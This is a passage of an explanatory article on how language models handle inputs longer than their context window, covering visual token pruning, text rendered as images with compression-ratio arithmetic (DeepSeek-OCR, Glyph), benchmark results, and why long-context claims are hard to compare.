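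Other methods merge similar visual tokens or drop those that seem unimportant. FastV, from 2024, measures how much attention each visual token gets in the model's second layer and discards the half that get the least. This cut the computation of one 13-billion-parameter model by 45 percent without lowering its scores. The discarded tokens have already entered the sequence, so the method saves time more than window space.

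Researchers have also turned text into pictures to save tokens. An ordinary scanned page takes more tokens as an image than as text under the usual rule for open models, but a page with very dense, small type takes fewer. The saving is

compression ratio r = text tokens / visual tokens

If a visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels and a text token holds four characters, each character gets 1,024 / (4r) = 256/r pixels, including the space around it. DeepSeek-OCR, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in October 2025, merges patches further, so that each token covers 64 by 64 pixels. The table shows the space for one character, assuming it is twice as high as it is wide:

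| Compression ratio | 32 × 32 pixels per token | 64 × 64 pixels per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 × 23 pixels | 23 × 45 pixels |
| 4 | 6 × 11 pixels | 11 × 23 pixels |
| 10 | 4 × 7 pixels | 7 × 14 pixels |
| 20 | 3 × 5 pixels | 5 × 10 pixels |

With 32-pixel tokens, letters become illegible somewhere between compression ratios of four and ten. Larger tokens keep the letters readable, but each vector must then represent 40 characters at a ratio of ten and 80 at a ratio of twenty. DeepSeek-OCR reproduced text with about 97 percent precision at ratios up to ten, and about 60 percent at twenty. Even 97 percent is risky for material such as order numbers. If errors hit characters independently, a ten-digit number would be reproduced correctly only 74 percent of the time.

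Vision models also find it easier to transcribe a page than to use its contents. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) published Glyph in October 2025, a system that renders long texts as page images and gives them to a vision model. At three- to fourfold compression, it matched text models of similar size, such as Qwen3-8B, on tests with long inputs. VTCBench, a benchmark from late 2025, tests whether models can find facts in such images, connect facts that share few words with the question, and answer from long conversations. Most vision models could read the text but did poorly when they had to link distant parts of it. Training helps with this. MMProLong, the small model that Wang and colleagues trained on questions about long PDF files, improved on VTCBench without being trained for that test.

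### Source length and window length

All these methods let a model handle sources longer than its window. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 percent on the BABILong questions, with inputs of up to a million tokens, while never holding more than 16,000 tokens in its context. Opus 4.5 scored 92 percent on the same questions, although the longest inputs were five times the size of its window. Glyph's developers estimate that, with stronger compression, a model with a 128,000-token window could handle tasks with about a million tokens of text.

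Each of these systems could truthfully be described as handling a million tokens, and a search agent could be described as handling a hundred million, since its limit is mainly the size of the disk. For questions whose answer is in a few passages, such an agent is at least as useful as a real million-token window. It is much less useful for questions that depend on the whole source, because it never has more than a small part of the source in its context.

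A claim that a model can handle extremely long input is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many tokens the model received at once, whether it could use search tools, and how much of the source the test questions required. The same applies to products that combine these methods, such as a programming tool that compacts its history inside a million-token window. If such a tool does well on a very long job, the summary the model wrote along the way may have helped more than the length of its window.
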